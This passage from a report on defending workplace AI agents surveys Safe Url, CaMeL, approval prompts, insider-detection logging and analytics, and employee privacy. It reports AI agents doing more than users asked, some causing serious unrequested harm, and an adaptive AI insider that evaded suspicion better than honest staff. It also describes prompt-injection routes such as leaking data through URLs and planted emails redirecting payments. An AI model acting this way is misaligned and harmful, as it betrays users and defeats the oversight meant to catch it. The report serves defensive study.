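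OpenAI's Safe Url is a safeguard of this kind for web addresses. Opening an address tells the site's owner exactly which address the agent requested. If an attacker gets an agent to add private data to the end of an address, the attacker can read the data in the site's logs, and the user may see nothing. EchoLeak took data out of Microsoft's Copilot through the address of an image in much this way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the safeguard works:

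1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, builds an index of the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it without interrupting the user.
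4. If it is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for a decision.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site may forward visitors to a different site. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through them without thinking.

Safe Url is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a URL, so a page in the index may still contain lies or hostile instructions. It hinders ordinary work on pages that the crawler has not recorded. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and according to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT then asks for confirmation of every link to those sites.

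OpenAI says in its March account that most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because its safety training leads the agent to refuse. OpenAI gives no detection or false positive rate for Safe Url, and does not report how often users see the warning or what they do next.

CaMeL, a research design, tracks content more completely. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules before each action. A document can supply data to the program but cannot silently change its commands. Filters and probes estimate how likely an attack is, whereas CaMeL's rules produce the same result every time.

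Fixed rules can still allow too much, and the usual tests may not reveal this, since an attack may fail only because the agent never tried the harmful action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured what a defence would permit if the agent did try. At each step of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the study offered the defence some tool calls that the task needed and some that it did not. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The agent has to update one scheduled payment, while an attacker wants it to redirect another. Both actions use the same tool with different details, so a rule based only on the tool's name has to allow both or neither.

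The researchers tested five defences, including CaMeL and Claude Code's auto mode, and gave more weight to actions that would do more harm. The defences differed widely in how much unneeded access they left open. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A company does not necessarily have to give up useful work to get a tighter defence. The scores changed with the model that made the decisions and when the researchers repeated the same questions, so a small difference between two products may mean little.

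For the supplier list, tracking would show that the destination came from an email, not from the manager. A rule could hold the transfer on that basis, without judging whether the approval was genuine. The same rule would also hold a request from the real auditors, since their address would normally arrive by email too. If the company exempted addresses already in its records, an attacker who had taken over the auditors' mailbox would pass the check. Safe Url would help only if the data left in a web address, because OpenAI describes it as covering links, searches and page visits, not email attachments.

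### Confirmation by a person

The manager knows whether she approved the transfer, so the simplest check is to ask her. The question has to reach her by a route that the email's sender does not control, such as a prompt on her phone, because a reply to the email would go to the person making the claim. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents made a similar mistake when they messaged a supposedly stolen account to ask whether someone had stolen it.

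The closest measurements are of approval prompts that appear inside Claude Code rather than in a separate channel. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

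Auto mode blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, and it also blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 per cent), so adding these reviewers to the automatic check would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic had a reason to publish this result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that was not theirs and had little to lose, and a finance manager might take more care over her own suppliers. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, because it fits what Anthropic sees in ordinary use, where users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. But they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people will read a question and say no when it concerns something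 they care about.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

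Sending these prompts to the manager through a separate channel would prevent a person who had deceived the agent from answering in her place. She might still approve them without reading them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations which users passively click through may create an illusion of oversight. Requiring confirmation only for a few serious actions should help, for the reason given in the discussion of rare alarms.

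The wording of the question also matters. If the agent wrote it, it might repeat the attacker's story and ask her to confirm a transfer she had supposedly already approved. Software outside the agent could instead show her the file's name and the full destination address, which would give her enough information to notice that she never approved the transfer. She could still miss an address that differs slightly from the auditors' real one, and the check fails if a thief has her phone. It also interrupts her briefly and delays the real auditors when she is in a meeting.

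### Using several checks together

Chu's argument that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another is too strong for these checks if taken literally. Auto mode's second model never reads incoming mail, but it can block an action that the mail led to. If the false message only persuaded the agent to leave a disputed invoice out of the manager's summary, the agent would send nothing and run no command, so the second model would have no action to examine. Of the five checks, only the filter and the probe would have a chance of detecting the manipulation.

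Anthropic combines both kinds of detector. A probe scans tool results and, if it finds a likely injection, adds a warning to the text the agent receives. An attack must get past the probe and also produce an action that a second model, which is not shown the attack, classifies as legitimate. This is a good reason to expect the two checks to make different mistakes. However, Anthropic gives no separate figures for the probe, so its results do not show how much each check contributes.

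How the checks are combined affects both missed attacks and false alarms. If any check can stop a task by itself, an attack has to get past all of them, but every false alarm interrupts someone. In Kale and Vishwanath's arrangement, the probe only selects results for a slower check, which can clear false alarms but never receives the attacks that the probe misses. Anthropic's two-stage decision has the same trade-off, since the second stage removes most of the false positives but lets more attacks through.

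## Detecting insiders who work through an agent

A detector for a deceived agent looks for signs such as an instruction planted in an email or an action the user never requested. Both signs would be absent if a salesperson who is about to resign asked the office agent to collect every client file. The salesperson is authorised to give the order and to open each file, and the agent does what it was told. An action-to-task check would find that the actions match the request, and a filter would find no planted instruction.

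This salesperson's activity is suspicious because they look after 30 clients but have asked for the files of 900, colleagues in the same job open a few dozen files a day, and the copies are going to a private storage account. An investigator has to judge whether the purpose and pattern of the work fit the person's job, which requires records from several systems and some idea of what ordinary work looks like.

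### From the person to the data

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 white paper from a company that sells security monitoring, describes the record an investigator needs as a chain from user to agent to tool to the system the tool acts on. The investigator also needs the instruction, which may be the only evidence of what the person wanted. For the salesperson, a complete record would show:

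1. who signed in, and from which device and place
2. which agent did the work
3. what the salesperson asked for
4. which tools the agent called in response
5. which files it copied, and where they went

A login identifies an account rather than the person using it, so the first link can be wrong. A thief who logs in from another country may be exposed by their location, but the attackers in the Binance theft worked from a developer's own computer, so the device and location would have looked normal.

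The second link depends on whose credentials the agent uses. If it uses the salesperson's login, the file server records that the salesperson opened 900 files, as it would if the salesperson had opened them by hand. If it uses a service account that 40 people share, the server records only that account, and any of the 40 could have given the instruction.

One agent may also use several credentials. In Exabeam's example, an agent uses a key to access a code repository, a service account to query a database and its own address to send email. The logs then appear to show three unrelated actors, each of which may have done nothing unusual. Exabeam says it cannot yet reliably link such credentials to one agent, and advises companies to standardise them and record who created or started each agent. Few companies may be ready for this. Jackson reports that only 30 per cent of organisations in BeyondID's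 survey regularly mapped non-human identities, such as agents, to their critical assets.

*AEBA* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes that every action by an agent produce a cryptographically signed record in a common format. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, so its publication does not mean that vendors will adopt the format.

The instruction may also be missing, as it was in the DTEX demonstration. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* describes an investigation at an unnamed organisation in which an insider's conversations with an AI tool were the turning point, because no technical evidence tied the person to activity on the servers. DTEX sells software that captures prompts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful. Even a captured prompt may not reveal intent, since a thief and a salesperson preparing a handover could both write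 "Collect the client files".

### What workplace agents record

Whether an employer has these records depends on the product, the subscription and the settings. The table compares the main products. Its entries for ChatGPT and Gemini are based on Exabeam's account.

| Record | User | Text of the instruction | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork event stream | Email address | Off by default | Tool calls and approvals; file paths if the employer turns on tool details |
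| Claude session transcripts | User ID, linked to an email address | Included | Tool calls and the text of results, shortened by default |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Named | Message number only | Files read, created or changed |
| ChatGPT Enterprise logs | Email address and user ID | Included | Tool calls |
| Gemini Enterprise logs | Not always shown by default | Included | Tool calls |

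Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes Cowork's event stream, which sends data only after an administrator sets a destination. An identifier links everything the agent did in response to a single prompt. The stream also records whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already given permission. An employer can choose to include the text of prompts for sessions that start in the desktop application, but sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata, such as times and tool names.

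Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic compiles the transcripts on its own servers from the requests that reach the model. A transcript should therefore include the kind of order that DTEX's software missed, which an employee sent from a phone to the agent on a work computer. Transcripts are available only if the employer has an enterprise plan and has enabled the feature, and the employee has signed in with the company account. They don't cover some Claude Code sessions, including those that run through another company's cloud.

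A transcript shows what the model received and returned, but not everything that happened on the computer. If a file never reached the model, its contents will not be in the transcript. An investigator would also need the computer's logs to establish what left the company.

The compliance records available for agents change quickly. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026), a July post by an employee of the security vendor Akto, warned that Cowork was missing from all of Anthropic's compliance records on every plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced transcripts that fill much of that gap. A security team that relied on the older advice might not look for them.

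Microsoft's audit log for Copilot lists the files Copilot used and any sensitivity labels on them, but replaces the text of each message with a number. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft did this for privacy and security, much as its email log omits the subject line and body. Investigators can retrieve the text through eDiscovery, a tool for legal searches. For agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, the log keeps only a conversation number, and Microsoft says a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. In the salesperson's case, the list of 900 files would be enough to start an inquiry without the prompt.

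OpenAI provides compliance logs to business customers, and in December 2025 it added records of administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of its coding agent. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a service that copies these logs into a company's own database, warns that the service can fetch only the last 30 days of several of them. A company that starts collecting them after an incident may therefore miss relevant records. In the OpenAI recording-device case, the questions about meeting rooms allegedly began six weeks before staff found the device. The agent in that case was internal and its logging rules are not public, but a 30-day record would have missed about the first two weeks of such a pattern.

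### How behaviour analytics scores a person

Behaviour analytics scores departures from a baseline, a statistical summary of what a person or an agent normally does. Commercial vendors seldom publish their formulas, but *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for one such system.

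Their measure of departure from the baseline is

deviation = |x − μ| / σ

where x is the latest count of some activity, μ is the person's running average and σ is the usual spread around it. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ so that the software never divides by zero.) If the salesperson normally opens 20 client files a day with a spread of 5, a day with 35 files has a deviation of 3. A day with 900 has a deviation of 176, which the system cuts to 6 so that one spike cannot swamp everything else. After each count, the new average is 8 per cent of that count plus 92 per cent of the old average.

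The system also compares people with others in the same role. If the whole sales team opens hundreds of files at the end of the quarter, a salesperson who does the same is not unusual. The system then combines any deviation with other evidence, such as suspicious email, to produce a risk score.

The score must exceed a threshold that starts at 4.24 for an ordinary employee and is 1.2 points higher for an administrator, whose job involves more unusual access. The threshold falls for anyone whom an earlier alarm correctly identified as malicious and rises slightly after a false alarm. A confirmed alarm also requires at least two kinds of evidence. For the salesperson, the second could be a transfer to an outside address.

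After that, an analyst examines the underlying logs. Exabeam's product groups related alarms into one case with a timeline, but the company says the product "does not attempt to infer intent". Someone still has to find out whether a manager asked the salesperson to prepare a handover. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists human effort and the need for speed among the past obstacles to insider detection, and argues that AI agents could take on more of the work. An agent could gather the logs faster, but it would have no record of a conversation in the manager's office unless someone supplied one.

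### Results on the CERT data

Researchers usually test insider detectors on the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which contain simulated logs of an organisation's staff, some of whom are malicious. Kausar and colleagues wrongly call CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". They used release r4.2, reduced to 252 users over 501 days, with records of logins, devices, files, web use and email.

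They scored each method by person and by user-day, meaning one person's activity on one day. Of the 76,622 user-days, 966 (1.26 per cent) were malicious. The table gives the results by person and the number of false alarms per day.

| Method | Malicious users flagged | Flagged users who were malicious | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 100.0% | 32.6% | 79.7 |
| Isolation Forest | 90.0% | 46.0% | 15.1 |
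| One-class SVM | 71.4% | 32.9% | 7.6 |
| New method, email evidence only | 60.0% | 42.9% | 0.7 |
| New method, all evidence | 81.4% | 57.6% | 6.3 |

Isolation Forest and one-class SVM are standard statistical methods for finding unusual records. The new method, which requires several kinds of evidence, produced fewer than half as many false alarms as Isolation Forest but missed more malicious users.

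The results look much worse when counted by user-day. The published scores imply that the new method, using all its evidence, flagged about 190 of the 966 malicious days, or one in five, and that about 94 per cent of its alarms were false. It did better when counted by person because a malicious user counts as caught after one correct alarm, even if the method missed all their other malicious days.

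The results by person also depend on an unrealistic group of users. The percentages fit a total of 70 malicious users, which would be more than a quarter of the 252. On that count, the new method flagged 57 malicious users and 42 of the 182 innocent ones, a false positive rate of 23 per cent. At the same rates, in a company with 10,000 employees, ten of them malicious, it would flag about eight of the ten and 2,300 innocent people. Almost all the alarms would be false because malicious users are so rare, a problem that also affects alarms about prompt injection.

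These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. Kausar and colleagues mention a language model that another team trained on CERT v6.2 with strong results, but that team used a different release and unit of analysis. A detector can also score much lower outside the setting its designers built. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed insiders and false accusations, two versions of Kausar and colleagues' method scored 0.898 and 0.944 in their own simulated office, while the version for CERT scored 0.675. Their email classifier, trained on messages from the energy company Enron, caught none of the suspicious messages in a synthetic set about running technical facilities. After they adjusted its threshold for the new messages, it flagged 94 per cent of them.

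A more basic weakness of CERT is that it contains no agents. Its logs include no prompts, tool calls or service accounts shared by several people, so a test on CERT cannot show whether a detector would connect the salesperson to the agent's work. Some of the usual warning signs may also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing once staff have agents. Kausar and colleagues' detector uses after-hours activity and file copying as warning signs, but an honest employee's agent might work and copy files overnight. DTEX's simulated thefts took less than half an hour, so a detector that scores whole days could also report a theft hours after it ended.

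*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) adds that the CERT dataset predates workplace tools such as Slack and has few malicious users. The paper also reports that existing detectors did substantially worse on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset in which language models play the staff. In Ferrel's own simulation, an adaptive AI insider drew less suspicion than innocent colleagues, though this result may not carry over to real workplaces.

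### What DTEX, Exabeam and Microsoft offer

All three companies have extended their insider monitoring to agents, but they start from different records. DTEX starts with records from the employee's computer. It says its AI Risk Management product distinguishes human actions from an agent's and connects the agent's instructions to what it did, which would strengthen two of the weakest links in the chain. The supporting evidence comes from one early deployment at an unnamed customer, where DTEX says it found an agent exposing sensitive data while working within its permissions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the product was still in private preview in June 2026 and that DTEX claims early deployments of its new tools saved each analyst more than 40 hours a month. Neither claim shows how many insiders the product catches or how many innocent people it flags.

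Exabeam's product collects logs from AI services and other company systems, and raises an alarm when, for example, someone uses an agent's tools for the first time, creates an agent or sends far more requests than usual. Exabeam acknowledges that such signals mean little individually. It considers its monitoring most complete when an agent has its own account in the company's staff directory, because the software can then treat the agent like another employee. In one of its scenarios, an insider reconfigures such an agent to send customer data outside the company, and the product detects that the agent is reading records it has never used before. The scenario illustrates the design and is not based on a reported trial.

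Exabeam's descriptions of its software also changed during 2026. In February, the list of common questions on a product page stated that the software "does not baseline agent behavior". By May, *Agent Behavior Analytics (ABA)* advertised baselines for agents. The July white paper describes them in more detail, but several of the features that would connect an agent's scattered credentials were still in development, so a buyer would need to ask which functions work today.

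Microsoft has added agents to Insider Risk Management, which already scored employees. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* announced a policy that would apply automatically to agents built on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms, with a rollout planned for March and April 2026. However, *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, a Microsoft training page, says that agents are not covered by default and that administrators must add them to policies themselves. The automatic policy may be an exception. Administrators should check which agents are covered either way, because according to the training page, an agent outside every policy produces no risk signal even while it is sending data out.

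The training page describes alarms for prompt injection, sensitive information in prompts and answers, and the removal of data. These alarms concern the agent, and a high score for it does not identify the person responsible. If one salesperson misuses an agent that 40 people use, the investigator still needs a record that connects the requests to that salesperson.

None of these accounts gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for insiders who work through agents. There also appears to be no published independent test of the three products on this problem, so their accuracy is less well established than their features. A useful test would give honest and dishonest staff the same agents, include some shared accounts and hijacked logins, and report the errors by person.

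### When agents change what is normal

A baseline built from an employee's past behaviour becomes unreliable when the employee starts using an agent. A salesperson who used to open 20 files a day may have the agent summarise 200 for a legitimate report. If a company applied Kausar and colleagues' formula to daily counts, the counts from before the change would still have 31 per cent of the weight in the average after 14 working days and 10 per cent after 28. Honest staff could therefore set off alarms for several weeks after a company introduces agents.

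Comparing the salesperson with colleagues who have the same agent would help, though the first few people to adopt it would have no such colleagues. The company could also give the agent its own baseline. Exabeam says most of its baselines take about 14 days to form and some take 28, and the rules that depend on them do not run until then. An agent that exists for only an afternoon never gets a baseline, so the company has to rely on fixed rules, such as an alarm whenever client files go to an address outside the company.

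### Alerts about innocent staff

Some systems monitor people more closely after certain events at work. One of Microsoft's templates starts scoring an employee after a poor performance review, a demotion or messages that may be threatening or harassing. Another starts when someone resigns. There is a case for both, since a grievance or a new job can motivate theft, but most people who receive a bad review steal nothing. Monitoring them more closely will also turn up more of their unusual but harmless behavior.

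Microsoft replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default and restricts who can see the cases. This protects employees from a reviewer's curiosity or prejudice, but does not reduce false alarms. The CERT results suggest that requiring two kinds of evidence produces fewer false alarms but misses some insiders. A company can also make it a rule never to discipline anyone on the basis of a score alone.

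Agents add another way for an employer to accuse the wrong person. A stranger's email may deceive an agent into copying files, or the agent may do more than its user wanted, as Anthropic found in some Claude Code sessions. If the agent uses the employee's credentials, the file server records its actions as the employee's in both cases. The employee's instruction and the text the agent read can show that the employee was not at fault, so employees can benefit when their employer keeps a record of prompts.

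### Reading employees' prompts

Employees also have reasons to want those records kept private. People ask agents about their health, their pay or disputes with a manager, and Anthropic warns that its transcripts contain personal data and passwords unmasked. An analyst searching the records for stolen client files could also read this private information.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (2016) limits what an employer may do with such records. The employer must have a lawful basis for processing personal data (Article 6), collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it no longer than necessary (Article 5). Article 9 gives extra protection to information about health and trade-union membership, both of which could appear in a prompt. Article 88 lets member states set more specific rules for employment, including monitoring at work, so an international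 company may not be able to use the same settings everywhere.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his personal messages on a work chat account and then dismissed him. The court held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. Among other things, they had not established whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. A general ban on personal use was not enough by itself to justify the monitoring. In the United States, the rules vary by state. New York's Civil Rights Law, for example, requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to give new staff written notice.

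A business that buys the monitoring from an AI company still has these duties. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, concludes that OpenAI's terms leave the business customer responsible for obtaining consent and following the law.

One reasonable compromise is to monitor metadata routinely and read the text of prompts only when a specific alarm justifies it and a second person approves. Microsoft keeps its audit log separate from the text of prompts, which suits this approach. In the salesperson's case, the log would show 900 files, and the investigator could then ask to read that day's prompts without seeing a question about a medical appointment in March.

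The employer also has to decide how long to keep the text. Anthropic stores transcripts from users' computers for six years by default, although customers can set a shorter period. An employer would find it hard to show that it needs six years of every employee's prompts to catch thefts that usually come to light much sooner. But if it deletes them after 30 days, it may lose the record of how a slow theft began, or a message that would have cleared someone.
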